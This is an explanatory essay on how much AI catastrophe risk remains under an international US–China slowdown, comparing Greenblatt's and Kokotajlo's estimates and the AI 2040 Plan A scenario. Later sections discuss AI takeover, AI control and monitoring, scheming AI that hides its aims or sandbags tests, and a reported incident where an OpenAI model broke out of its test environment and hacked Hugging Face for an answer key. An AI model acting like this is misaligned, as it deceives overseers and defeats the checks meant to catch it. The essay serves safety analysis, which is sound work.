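# How much catastrophe risk remains under a successful international AI slowdown

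## What the slowdown plans propose

An international AI slowdown is an agreement between governments to develop the most capable AI systems more slowly than companies could. The plans discussed here centre on the United States and China, because the leading AI companies are American and their closest competitors are Chinese. The aim is to delay superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task, until people better understand how to build it safely.

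The researchers who recommend a slowdown do not think it would make superintelligence safe. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the most favourable of the five plans he described in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if governments follow the plan he and his colleagues published in July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both men support the July 2026 plan, Kokotajlo because he thinks every alternative is worse.

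Figures like these are estimates of residual risk, which is the probability of catastrophe that an author still assigns if governments or companies carry out a given plan. They don't account for how likely anyone is to adopt the plan.

### The basic concepts

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the law and security publication Lawfare a slightly stricter definition of superintelligence than the one above. The AI must be better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. He said nobody has such a system yet, though several companies openly say they are trying to build one.

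Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. A bad enough alignment failure in a capable enough system could lead to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI systems. AI already writes much of the code at AI companies, but people still direct the experiments and decide what to train next. If AI systems took over the whole process, each generation could produce its successor sooner, and the successor would be a better researcher. Kokotajlo guesses that going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take between a few months and a year, though he calls this guess very uncertain. That would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes.

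Lead time is the time a plan makes available for safety work before competition forces developers to build more capable AI. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months on safety before the rival catches up, and any further delay puts it behind. An agreement that also binds the rival removes this limit, which is the main reason for making the agreement international.

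Handoff is the point at which humans entrust further AI development, and the safety work on it, to AI systems. All the plans below that involve serious safety work prepare for it in some way. After handoff, people no longer check each step themselves, so a great deal depends on whether those systems are trustworthy.

### Greenblatt's tiers of 2025

Greenblatt ordered his plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do for safety. Lead time decreases as political will does.

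Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for heavy investment in safety while AI capability rises slowly and under control. Plan B lacks that cooperation, but the US government secures one to three years for a concentrated safety effort. Plan C relies on a single leading AI company, which uses its lead of two to nine months over competitors to work on the problem of misaligned AI. That is too little time for a long research programme, so the company aims for a quick, possibly makeshift handoff.

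In Plan D, even the company is mostly unconvinced of the risk. A small team inside it tries to use a limited amount of computing power to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to reduce the risk, and the only thing still worth doing is building political will.

The range is wide, since ten years is sixty times the two months at the bottom of Plan C. The tiers are more like circumstances that people who work on AI safety might face than options they can choose between, because most of them cannot choose how much political will exists. This helps explain why Greenblatt argued that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, where the staff and leadership of AI companies matter most, even though Plan A carries the lowest risk in his estimates.

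### The 2026 scenario

The plan behind Kokotajlo's figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*. It is a year-by-year story of how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligence, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo as authors. Greenblatt worked on both documents, so the 7% and the 15% come from connected groups.

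The same organisation's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario is a recommendation. It assumes that the American government chooses well and estimates what would follow if other countries pursue their own interests, including by cheating. Kokotajlo calls this method "scenario scrutiny", because many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody writes down, step by step, what carrying them out would involve.

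In a comment collected in the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt said the plan "isn't likely to happen, but pushing for something like this seems worthwhile".

The newer plan is meant to address five problems, listed here in Kokotajlo's order of concern: loss of control over AI, concentration of power in whoever commands it, a third world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states. Greenblatt's 2025 tiers addressed only misalignment, so the newer plan has more to accomplish and more ways to fail.

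The plan has four principles. The first is to buy time by having governments prohibit intelligence explosions, so that AI improves each year at closer to its historic pace. The second is research transparency, which means companies publish what happens in the data centres where they develop and train new models, while customers' exchanges with finished models stay private. The third is broad diffusion, which means letting more companies in more countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single company or government holds an overwhelming advantage. The fourth is reversibility, which means that if the agreement collapses, the data centres built since it began are destroyed, an idea called mutually assured compute destruction.

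The principles depend on one another. Kokotajlo thinks that diffusion follows largely from the other measures, because competitors will soon catch up with leading companies that publish their methods and cannot race ahead. Reversibility is meant to fix a problem that the rest of the plan creates, since computing power keeps accumulating during the years of restraint.

In the scenario, AI systems become more useful through 2027 and 2028, AI companies grow richer, and Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By the 2028 presidential election AI is the leading issue, and in 2029 the new administration puts one of several competing plans into effect. In the version the authors recommend, the plan is a deal with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted them calling it a "verified slowdown", and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* described it as essentially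 an arms control deal, in which each country gets time to become confident that its systems are safe without fearing that the other will neglect safety and pull ahead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the fullest short account of what happens next. The essay is by a contributor to the scenario who speaks only for himself. He writes that China has reasons to accept, because it shares some of the American worries about disruption and loss of control, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither government trusts the other, and the terms have to work even if both want to cheat.

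The plans begin by controlling advanced AI chips, which only a handful of companies can design or manufacture. All of these companies are in the United States, China or places strongly influenced by one of the two. The two governments would take joint control of new production, trace existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors could enter. Some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and the essay allows one to two years to get it ready. Data centres that only run existing models for customers could operate under lighter rules, because builders can limit the connections between chips so severely that training a new model there becomes extremely inefficient.

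From the early 2030s the two countries let AI advance again, and quickly. They set a ceiling on capability and raise it together, and the resulting systems are available worldwide. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the top human experts. People do not yet have to trust these systems fully, because they work inside guarded data centres where other AI systems and humans monitor them. Vast numbers of these systems do alignment research.

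The pause ends when people are confident that alignment is solved. In the story, around 2040, they give aligned AI systems the final say over a few dangerous matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, its assumed date without a deal. The later date is partly a storytelling convenience. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved, and the Astral Codex Ten essay accepts waiting until 2100 if aligned AI systems advise it.

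The earlier date matters more for judging the plan. Larsen's median for superintelligence is 2030, but Kokotajlo expects it sooner, and his median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, an agreement reached in 2029 might come after the intelligence explosion had started. His 15% estimate assumes that the world carries out the plan, and on his timeline it may have to start earlier than it does in the story. He also told Lawfare that he may have been wrong to write a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make an agreement with China more likely.

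The plan slows the approach to superintelligence, but society still has to absorb more change in ten years than in any previous decade. In the scenario, economic output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the rest live well on a public dividend.

### The same letters with different meanings

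The 2026 scenario has its own lettered plans, and most of the letters no longer mean what they meant in 2025. Plans B, C and D are what a US president might do without a deal with China. In Plan D, American companies go through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can. Plan C adds regulation, but only as much as the American lead over China allows. Kokotajlo estimates that lead at about six months, so the delay would also last only months. Plan B combines Plan C with action to slow China against its will, which could mean strict export controls, cyber sabotage or, at the extreme, military strikes on its AI facilities. Plan S is an indefinite shutdown of frontier AI development.

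| Letter | Greenblatt's tiers, 2025 | AI Futures Project's plans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation; about ten years of lead time | Verified US–China slowdown; superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| B | US government secures one to three years | US spends its lead on safety and also sabotages or otherwise obstructs Chinese AI |
| C | Leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | US spends its lead over China on safety |
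| D | Small team inside a company, with little support | Companies race at full speed |
| E | Almost no effort | (none) |
| S | (none) | Indefinite shutdown of frontier AI development |

Kokotajlo mentions an option left out of the five from 2026, in which the United States slows down alone and hopes that China does the same. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the two countries negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

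Plan C has changed least of Plans B, C and D. In both documents the leader gives up a few months of its lead for safety, but in 2025 the leader is a company ahead of other companies, and in 2026 it is a country ahead of another. The two Plan Bs could overlap in practice, since a government might try to secure its one to three years by obstructing China, but Greenblatt defines his by the time gained, while the newer plan is defined by the method. Plan D is the easiest to misread, because a company racing at full speed in the 2026 sense might still have the small safety team of Greenblatt's Plan D, or it might have nobody doing safety work, which would make it his Plan E. His risk estimate for Plan D therefore cannot be used as an estimate for the 2026 Plan D.

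"Plan A" comes closest to having a shared meaning, since both versions include international cooperation and about a decade of delay. But Greenblatt's tier specifies little beyond the cooperation, the delay and the slow, controlled progress they allow, while the 2026 plan is a specific agreement with its own inspectors, capability ceilings and rules for what happens if it breaks down.

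## The published estimates and what each one counts

Greenblatt's 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% are both risk estimates for Plan A, but they aren't comparable enough to show that Kokotajlo is about twice as pessimistic. Greenblatt counts only AI takeover, while Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" probably covers more. They may also make different assumptions about how long the agreement lasts.

### Greenblatt's range and the average across it

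Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E, the tier with almost no safety effort.

Each figure is the risk if the world ends up in a particular tier. When the tier is unknown, the overall risk is the average of the five figures, weighted by the probability of each tier.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Shlegeris, Greenblatt also gave an overall estimate. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, without assuming the world follows any particular plan. If he held both sets of beliefs at once, the average of his estimates for the tiers, weighted by how likely he thinks each tier is, should also be about 35%.

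That limits the probability Greenblatt can give the extreme tiers. He can give Plan A at most about 59%, because with any more the average would be below 35% even if every other tier were as dangerous as Plan E. He can give Plan E at most about 41%, because with any more the average would be above 35% even if every other tier were as safe as Plan A. These limits are loose, and his views may have changed between the podcast and the post.

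If Plan A had a 10% chance of happening, a number chosen only for illustration, the other four tiers would need an average risk of about 38% to bring the total to 35%. Plan A is much safer than the other tiers, but it would lower the total by only about three percentage points because it probably won't happen.

The same arithmetic explains why Greenblatt favours work on Plans C and D even though Plan A is the safest. Extra safety work in a tier lowers the overall risk by the reduction within that tier multiplied by the chance that the tier comes about. Plan A carries only 7 points of risk, so at a 10% chance of Plan A, removing all of it would lower the overall risk by 0.7 points. Suppose that Plans C and D together have a 50% chance, again an invented number, and that better preparation would lower the risk in each by 5 points, leaving most of it in place. The overall risk would then fall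 by 2.5 points.

This argument is about making a given tier safer, and the calculation changes for someone who can affect which tier the world gets. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points, almost as much as making Plan A perfectly safe in the example above. A campaigner who made an agreement slightly more likely could therefore do about as much good as a researcher who perfected the plan for it. Greenblatt's advice makes most sense if few people who work on AI safety can raise the chance of an agreement by even one percentage point.

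### Kokotajlo's 15% and the chance of adoption

Kokotajlo compares the plan's 15% risk to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", according to 80,000 Hours. The comparison is nearly exact, since one loaded chamber in six gives a risk of about 17%. He still recommends the plan because he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. By his estimates, the plan would reduce the risk by at least 35 percentage points.

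The figure is his own. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, may have a different estimate, and so may Lifland, Dean and Halstead. Greenblatt, the sixth author, gave his 7% for the tier he described in 2025, nine months before the newer plan came out. He may not think the newer plan carries the same risk.

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors as a group think there is a 5–20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. The newsletter writer Friedman reports lower estimates, from 3% to 15% among individual authors, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The wording may explain the difference, since something like Plan A is easier to achieve than Plan A itself.

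The estimates may also have changed. Lawfare mentioned in the introduction to its August interview with Kokotajlo that he had already changed his mind about how likely adoption was. In the interview, he described one encouraging event since publication. About 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

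The 15% is the chance of catastrophe if governments adopt the plan, so none of this changes it. Combining the two estimates gives a chance of roughly 1–3% that governments adopt the plan and catastrophe follows anyway, and 4–17% that they adopt it and avoid catastrophe. In the remaining 80–95% of cases, the world does something else and the 15% doesn't apply.

Friedman thinks the exercise is flawed because adoption is unlikely, and a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism of the plan's prospects but a weaker one of the 15% estimate, since people can reasonably ask how safe an agreement would be before they know whether anyone will sign it.

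These estimates don't isolate the effect of a plan. In a world where the United States and China agree to a slowdown, their governments are probably more afraid of AI than today's governments are, and better informed about it, so they would probably be more careful even without a treaty. Some of the low risk under Plan A therefore comes from the kind of world that would adopt it. Greenblatt orders his plans by political will, so the 68-point difference between Plans E and A measures the effect of greater will and everything that comes with it, of which ten years of lead time is only one part.

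### What counts as a catastrophe

The estimates differ in the outcome counted, in the condition attached and in how well they assume people carry out the plan.

| Estimate | Outcome counted | Condition | Execution assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan A: 7% | AI takeover | Strong international cooperation and about ten years of lead time | Heavy safety investment, slow and controlled progress |
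| Greenblatt, Plan E: 75% | AI takeover | Almost no political will | Almost no dedicated safety effort |
| Shlegeris and Greenblatt: 35% | Takeover by misaligned AI | None | Whatever people actually do |
| Shlegeris and Greenblatt: 50% | The same, plus authoritarian takeover and other catastrophic losses | None | Whatever people actually do |
| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours: roughly 15% | "Total catastrophe" | Plan A happens; unclear whether it must last | Probably includes ordinary mistakes |

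The interview's published summary does not define "total catastrophe". The phrase most naturally means any outcome that ruins the future for nearly everyone, whether through AI takeover, a permanent dictatorship, a world war or an engineered pandemic. Four of the five problems the 2026 plan addresses could lead to such an outcome. The fifth, mass unemployment, fits this reading less clearly, although Kokotajlo worries that people without jobs would lose political power as well as income.

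Greenblatt's estimate depends on which outcomes he counts. In the podcast, he raised his 35% to about 50% when he included other ways for AI development to go catastrophically wrong, such as a power grab by people who then do terrible things with the world. He doesn't count an AI takeover if the AI turns out to behave reasonably, or an extreme concentration of power that later disperses or ends up in fairly decent hands.

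Greenblatt's overall risk estimate rises by 15 points when he counts other outcomes besides takeover. His 7% estimate of takeover risk under Plan A is only 8 points below Kokotajlo's 15%. If broadening the question raised that 7% by the same proportion as it raises his overall estimate, it would become 10%. If it added the same 15 points, the 7% would become 22%. Kokotajlo's 15% lies between the two, so he and Greenblatt could agree completely about the danger of takeover.

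Neither adjustment is quite right, because an international agreement would change the other dangers as well. Kokotajlo argues that Plan A makes dictatorship much less likely. A company with a six-month lead might end up with vastly more capable AI than anyone else during an intelligence explosion, but not if progress stays slow. Publishing how companies train their models would also make it harder for a chief executive or a president to give AI systems a secret political agenda. If he is right, broadening the outcome should add fewer than 15 points under Plan A.

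In one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, the developers aligned their AI systems, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with the Chinese leader. Greenblatt's 7% excludes outcomes like this by definition, because no AI has taken control against human wishes, so counting them would add some risk to that figure. Kokotajlo's 15% presumably includes them.

All these estimates leave out futures that are merely disappointing, which for Greenblatt is a large omission. He guessed that if humans stay in control, stay sane, and live mostly under governments about as democratic as France is now, the future would still achieve only 10–20% of the possible value, on a scale where zero is a future run by an AI pursuing some arbitrary goal. He thought much of the loss would come from people failing to think carefully about what to do with the enormous resources available to them.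 His colleague Buck Shlegeris said that AI takeover is not by far the largest source of his uncertainty about how well the future will go, and named bad human choices among the other sources. The chance that things go well is therefore much lower than the 93% chance of avoiding takeover.

### An agreement that governments sign, or one that they keep

Greenblatt's 7% is conditional on the ten years of lead time. If a deal collapsed after two years, the world would have had roughly the lead time of Plan B and would face Plan B's higher risk. His estimate therefore leaves out most of the danger of an agreement ending early, and is closer to the risk that remains after a completed slowdown.

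Kokotajlo's assumption is less clear. When 80,000 Hours asked how Plan A was most likely to fail after governments had implemented it, he put regulators' mistakes first and the breakdown of the deal second. His estimate of catastrophe "given Plan A" might well include cases where the deal breaks down, but the phrase could just as easily mean that governments follow the plan to the end.

Friedman reports that the authors' analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. That figure may not be Kokotajlo's, since one of the authors described the estimates of the deal's decline as "my probabilistic estimates" when replying to readers in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. Checking whether it is consistent with the 15% is still useful.

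If the 15% covers everything that happens after adoption, including collapse, then at most 31% of failed agreements could end in catastrophe, even if every catastrophe came from a failed agreement, because 31% of 48% is about 15%. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control is more likely than not in a race like the present one. If failed agreements carried even a 50% risk, they alone would contribute 24 percentage points, well over his total.

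There are several ways to reconcile the numbers. The 15% may apply only if governments keep the agreement, or "seriously impaired" may include many agreements that survive in weakened form and still do some good. Kokotajlo may also think collapse is less likely than his colleagues do, or much less dangerous than a race today. He told 80,000 Hours that a broken agreement should leave the world no worse off than if nobody had made one, and perhaps somewhat better off because of the research done in the meantime. For all the figures to be consistent as stated, though, a broken agreement would have to be much safer than the present race.

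Whichever explanation is right, the 7% and the 15% may both be unreliable guides to what happens after governments sign, because the 7% leaves out most early endings and the 15% may do so too.

### How well people carry out the plan

Greenblatt defines his Plan A tier to include heavy safety investment, which rules out most of the ways the time could be wasted under a ten-year agreement. If officials stopped progress for ten years but funded almost no alignment research, they would have Plan A's lead time but not its safety investment.

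According to Astral Codex Ten, America "makes only good choices" in the 2026 scenario. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe based only on that scenario would be too low for the real world, where American officials would make mistakes.

Kokotajlo's estimate seems to allow for mistakes by regulators, since the failure he worries about most, and considers most likely, is that they will approve an AI system they wrongly believe to be safe. He thinks this would most probably happen in the early years of the plan, when they have had little time to learn.

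However, he is optimistic about alignment only under good conditions. Asked whether researchers would solve it with enough time, he answered "probably", but only "if we do Plan A really well". He thinks they won't actually solve it in time. His 15% is therefore most reasonably read as the risk if everyone carries out the plan with ordinary competence. The risk should be lower if they carry it out extremely well, and could be much higher if they adopt a weakened version.

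The weakened version matters because it may be the one that governments would accept. Kokotajlo thinks research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen. His co-authors thought it desirable but expected that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough, while Kokotajlo doesn't trust ordinary auditors to catch everything. An agreement with auditors and no public transparency would surely count as "something like" Plan A in the estimate of the chance of adoption, but on Kokotajlo's view it would carry more risk than the full plan. The 5–20% and the 15% therefore may not describe exactly the same agreement, so the multiplication earlier in this section is only a rough guide.

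### What the figures rest on

Greenblatt's 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% are individual judgements. The AI Futures Project has modelled parts of its scenario, including economic growth and how fast a covert project could advance, but neither total comes with a published calculation that others could check by changing the inputs. Greenblatt does calculate a weighted average, but it only combines his own judgements.

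Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, are the closest thing to experimental evidence. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team had run about 100. Most start a few months before AI systems take over AI research, with no agreement in place, and usually end with superintelligent systems that could easily seize control if they were misaligned.

About ten exercises began instead with the United States and China having informally agreed to try something like Plan A, though the players still had to negotiate the details and decide whether to go through with it. These went much better on average, but some failed. In roughly two of them, the governments restricted computing power without requiring transparency. Researchers had so little access to AI that they made little progress on alignment, and after a couple of years a new administration removed the limits.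 Developers then raced to build superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. The game that ended in dictatorship also seems to have started from this agreement, which would make about three failures in ten.

That rate is twice Kokotajlo's 15%, but it shouldn't replace his estimate. The games started from a handshake, while his figure starts from the plan itself. Two of the failures also involved a version of the plan that left out one of its four principles. Ten games are also far too few to distinguish between the estimates. If the true risk were 7%, ten games would pass without a catastrophe about half the time, and if it were 15%, about one time in five.

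The main problem with these games is that the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, so running more games would not show how hard alignment is. Any estimate of takeover risk depends heavily on that difficulty. Kokotajlo said that some of the games without an agreement ended well simply because that player had decided in favour of alignment. The games can still show how governments might behave under pressure, and they have turned up some outcomes that the authors might not have thought of.

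Some judgements about these plans come without figures. For example, one of the 2026 scenario's authors told a reader that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

That reader was far more pessimistic than Greenblatt or Kokotajlo, giving a 98% chance of human extinction, or at least the loss of any real human control over the future, if the major AI companies keep making regular progress in anything like the way they have so far. The reader thought that regulating the research while letting it continue would not lower the risk much. One anonymous comment from someone who admitted to only skimming the scenario is weak evidence about the plan, but it shows that disagreement about residual risk extends far beyond the range from 7% to 15%, which comes from two people who worked on the same plan and chose to support it.

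## Whether ten years of work would make superintelligence safe

Ten extra years help only if people use them to solve alignment, or at least to get far enough that handing over to AI is a reasonable risk. As thezvi noted, Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need the extra time but easy enough to solve before the agreement ends. Nobody knows whether alignment falls within that range of difficulty.

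### What the added years are for

Thomas Larsen said the plan is to scale quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pause only then. He was answering a critic who had read it as giving human researchers a decade to think while AI stays at its present level. In the story, alignment researchers get about five years with expert-level AI before handoff, and the earlier years are mostly preparation.

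80,000 Hours divides the alignment work into four stages. Developers begin with control, which means preventing even a misaligned AI from doing serious harm. Independently trained AI systems monitor one another, while adversarial teams keep looking for weaknesses in the defences. Second, developers try to make expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, using better training data, redesigned training methods and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system). They don't yet need a guarantee that it will behave well in every situation. Third, they use vast numbers of these systems for alignment research. Finally, they use the results to build AI that people can understand much better, or even prove safe.

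The plan therefore requires only modest alignment at first, because expert-level AI can have some flaws as long as the safeguards around it hold. It later requires much stronger alignment, because no safeguard is likely to contain a superintelligence that has such flaws.

Greenblatt and Larsen give more technical detail in the alignment roadmap, a supplement to the scenario. Another writer reorganised it in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. Greenblatt and Larsen called the roadmap a very rough draft and wrote it for the 2026 Plan C, in which a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months. They thought AI takeover was arguably the most likely outcome even if the company followed their advice. In the Alignment Forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, one of the scenario's authors explained that Plan A assumes far more lead time and relies on a long period with roughly human-level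 AI. The roadmap's methods look much like the stages listed by 80,000 Hours, so much of the difference in risk between the two plans has to come from having time to carry them out properly.

According to the distillation, the roadmap depends on two levels of capability. "Min-H" is the lowest level at which handoff could work, with an aligned AI taking over AI development and the continuing safety research. "Max-C" is the highest level at which control is still effective and practical. Greenblatt and Larsen would normally pause at Min-H, because AI at that level can speed up safety research far more than earlier systems could and is still fairly low-risk compared with later ones.

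This works best if AI reaches Min-H before Max-C. If it reaches Max-C first, developers have to choose between stopping with AI that can't yet take over the research and continuing with AI they can't contain. A company with a short lead might accept some risk of losing control to have more time at Min-H. A project with a large lead could stop earlier, improve its control methods, and still have enough time left after reaching Min-H. Ten years makes that possible, but better control methods may not exist.

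The roadmap's goal at handoff is corrigibility. A corrigible AI follows human instructions that come through the proper channel, such as a political institution, and doesn't resist when people try to oversee or modify it. This is an easier target than an AI that shares all human values, and it leaves people able to correct some mistakes.

### The argument from AI research labour

Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI systems could solve the problem in a few years if they were really aligned and thought at 100 times human speed.

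If a billion AI researchers worked 100 times faster than people, they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year. A thousand human researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, would do 10,000 researcher-years in a decade, which the AI systems could match in about three seconds. With so much labour available, progress would depend almost entirely on the parts of the work that AI can't speed up.

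Human checking is one such part. Suppose that aligning superintelligence would take people a century, and that AI can do its share 100 times faster. If humans still have to do 1% of the work, and the rest has to wait for them, the project takes about two years. If they have to do 10%, it takes about eleven years, which is longer than the slowdown. For the project to finish in three to five years, humans could do only about 2–4% of the work. More AIs wouldn't help, because they would be waiting for the same people.

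Greenblatt and Larsen expect a bottleneck of this kind. In the distillation, they say that once AI reaches Min-H, human understanding will probably limit how much research developers can safely use. Smarter AI wouldn't help much, because people would have to hold it back until they understood its work well enough to know it was correct. Developers could instead let AI systems check one another's research, but the result would then depend on whether the checkers are aligned.

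Checking alignment research done by AI would be hard even with enough people to do it. Nobody will have worked out how to align a superintelligence, so reviewers would have no known answer to compare with the AI's answer. If AI systems can run experiments much better than they can interpret the results, a billion of them could produce unreliable research in far greater quantities than anyone could check.

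The roadmap raises this concern too. Of the abilities AI might lack at handoff, it presents open-ended conceptual research that is hard to check, as in AI safety and philosophy, as the most worrying. On the *ai 2040 plan a* discussion page, a co-author of the scenario agreed that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

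Greenblatt and Larsen suggest several tests for this ability. Experts could judge the AI's work, or researchers could test the AI on unpublished work. They could also remove certain ideas from an AI's knowledge and see whether it rediscovers them. These are sensible ways to find out whether AI can reach conclusions that people have already reached, but the plan needs new conclusions, and the tests give less assurance about those.

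Kokotajlo's argument also assumes that his billion researchers are already aligned and aren't deceiving anyone, which is something the programme is supposed to achieve. This isn't quite circular, because aligning and guarding a human-level system should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. But an early mistake could spoil all the later work, because a misaligned AI might deliberately do poor alignment research, and people who didn't notice might then hand over to it.

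### Why safety takes calendar time

Kokotajlo expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence. They might have to reassess what they have built and restart some training runs with a different architecture. The field might also change its approach more than once, with many training runs and adjustments each time. Any of these changes could introduce an alignment problem that the previous system didn't have.

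AI researchers can plan a new training run very quickly, but the run still needs many chips for a long time. If developers had to restart four times and lost six months each time, they would lose two years, a fifth of the time available under Plan A. Under the 2026 Plan C, the first restart would use up the whole lead that Kokotajlo estimates America has over China.

Kokotajlo also expects a "safety tax", which is the extra resources needed to make a system safe. He compares it to the cost of putting seat belts and airbags in a car. Some of the tax may be money, but some may be computing power, which would also slow development. If developers had to use a fifth of their chips for safety work during a training run, a run that would have taken 100 days would take 125. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

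If he is right, a slowdown could prevent a catastrophe even if the technical problem is fairly easy, because every developer would take the extra safety measures and none would lose its lead by doing so. This is the strongest argument for extra time, because it doesn't require a billion AI researchers to discover anything profound.

Some critics doubt the time would be used well. Maxwell Tabarrok, in a comment collected by thezvi, asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 about making Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic released in 2026, safe. He thinks companies have made a lot of progress on alignment while improving their models, and he expects this to continue because customers want systems that behave well.

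His point about 2023 is a good argument against pausing too early, and Larsen answered that the plan pauses much later. The argument from customer demand is weaker, because companies can fix problems that customers complain about, such as an AI ignoring their instructions, but customers can't complain about a problem the AI is hiding from them.

### Failures that tests don't reveal

When 80,000 Hours asked why developers couldn't keep fixing problems as they appeared, Kokotajlo said a central reason was that failures can be hidden. An AI that is very smart and understands its own situation might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. By then it could be too late to correct it. Engineers normally make a product safer by watching how it fails and improving it, but the most dangerous AI failures might not appear during testing.

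The interviewer had in mind the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment. The model then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for an answer key.

People could see this failure, so OpenAI could learn from it and make another one less likely. An AI that hid its aims would give its developers no such warning. Cheating on a test is also much less serious than secretly planning to take over the world, but Kokotajlo expects future AI with longer-term goals to fail in far more ambitious ways.

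Greenblatt and Larsen's approach starts with tests that represent how the AI will behave in real use. Developers then train the AI to do better on some of the tests and keep the others back to check whether the improvement is general. If the AI isn't trying to deceive them, this is close to ordinary machine-learning work.

Scheming makes it much harder to test whether an AI is safe. A scheming AI deliberately misleads its developers about its aims or abilities, for example by doing worse on a test than it could. If it behaves well in a test, that is mainly evidence that it knows what the developers want to see. Even an AI that isn't scheming may behave differently because it recognises the test, or may have learned to value looking good on tests as an end in itself.

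The roadmap proposes to make progress by studying substitutes for real schemers. Researchers can train an AI to scheme on purpose and then try to detect or remove the behaviour. They can also study behaviour that has a similar structure without being deceptive in the same way. In one example from the distillation, an AI expresses conservative political views only when it is confident that the user is a conservative. A method that reliably finds or removes this hidden condition might also work on an AI that misbehaves only when it is confident nobody can stop it.

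Greenblatt warns that results from studying an AI trained to scheme may not transfer at all to one that developed the tendency naturally, because the two may be too different. Real schemers would be better to study, but they have good reason to avoid getting caught. He still thinks research on these substitutes is fairly likely to be workable. Control is easier to test because developers need to estimate only what an AI can do, not what it wants.

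Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new expert-level AI is a schemer, and that the tests catch 90% of schemers. If the AI passes, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 2%. If the tests catch only half, it falls to about 11%. These numbers are invented, and developers would have trouble measuring the real ones, because a schemer that passes the tests looks the same as an aligned AI. Ten years would let researchers try many more methods on many more substitutes for real schemers, but they still might not know how many real schemers they had missed.

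Developers can also look for hidden aims by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor, so developers can't count on this method improving as models become more capable. The report doesn't mean that Astra is misaligned, and one model developed in a race is limited evidence about what companies would build during a slowdown. Under Plan A, governments could refuse to approve systems whose reasoning people can't follow, even if those systems performed better.

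The research transparency in Plan A would also help, because outside researchers could look for problems that the developer had missed or preferred not to find. But they would still need methods that can reveal deliberate deception.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Even if the earlier stages succeed and people have expert-level AI that is honest and useful, they still have to get from there to systems far more capable than any they have tested.

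In the distillation, Greenblatt's answer is to get AI into a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all three respects. People then only have to get the first generation into the basin, rather than align superintelligence directly, because each generation improves the next.

For the same quality of work before handoff, the total risk depends heavily on whether this correction happens. Suppose the first generation after handoff has a 4% chance of becoming catastrophically misaligned. If that chance halves with each new generation, the total risk stays below 8% no matter how many generations follow. If it stays at 4%, the total risk after ten generations is about 34%.

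Later AI systems may be better at alignment, since they would be better researchers and could spend far more effort on each problem. But they would have to align systems more capable than themselves, as humans did before them. A hidden flaw could pass from one generation to the next, especially if an early AI deliberately trained its successors to share its aims. Under a plan with a short lead, the AI systems would face this problem while trying to stay ahead of competitors. Plan A should give them more time, as long as the agreement holds.

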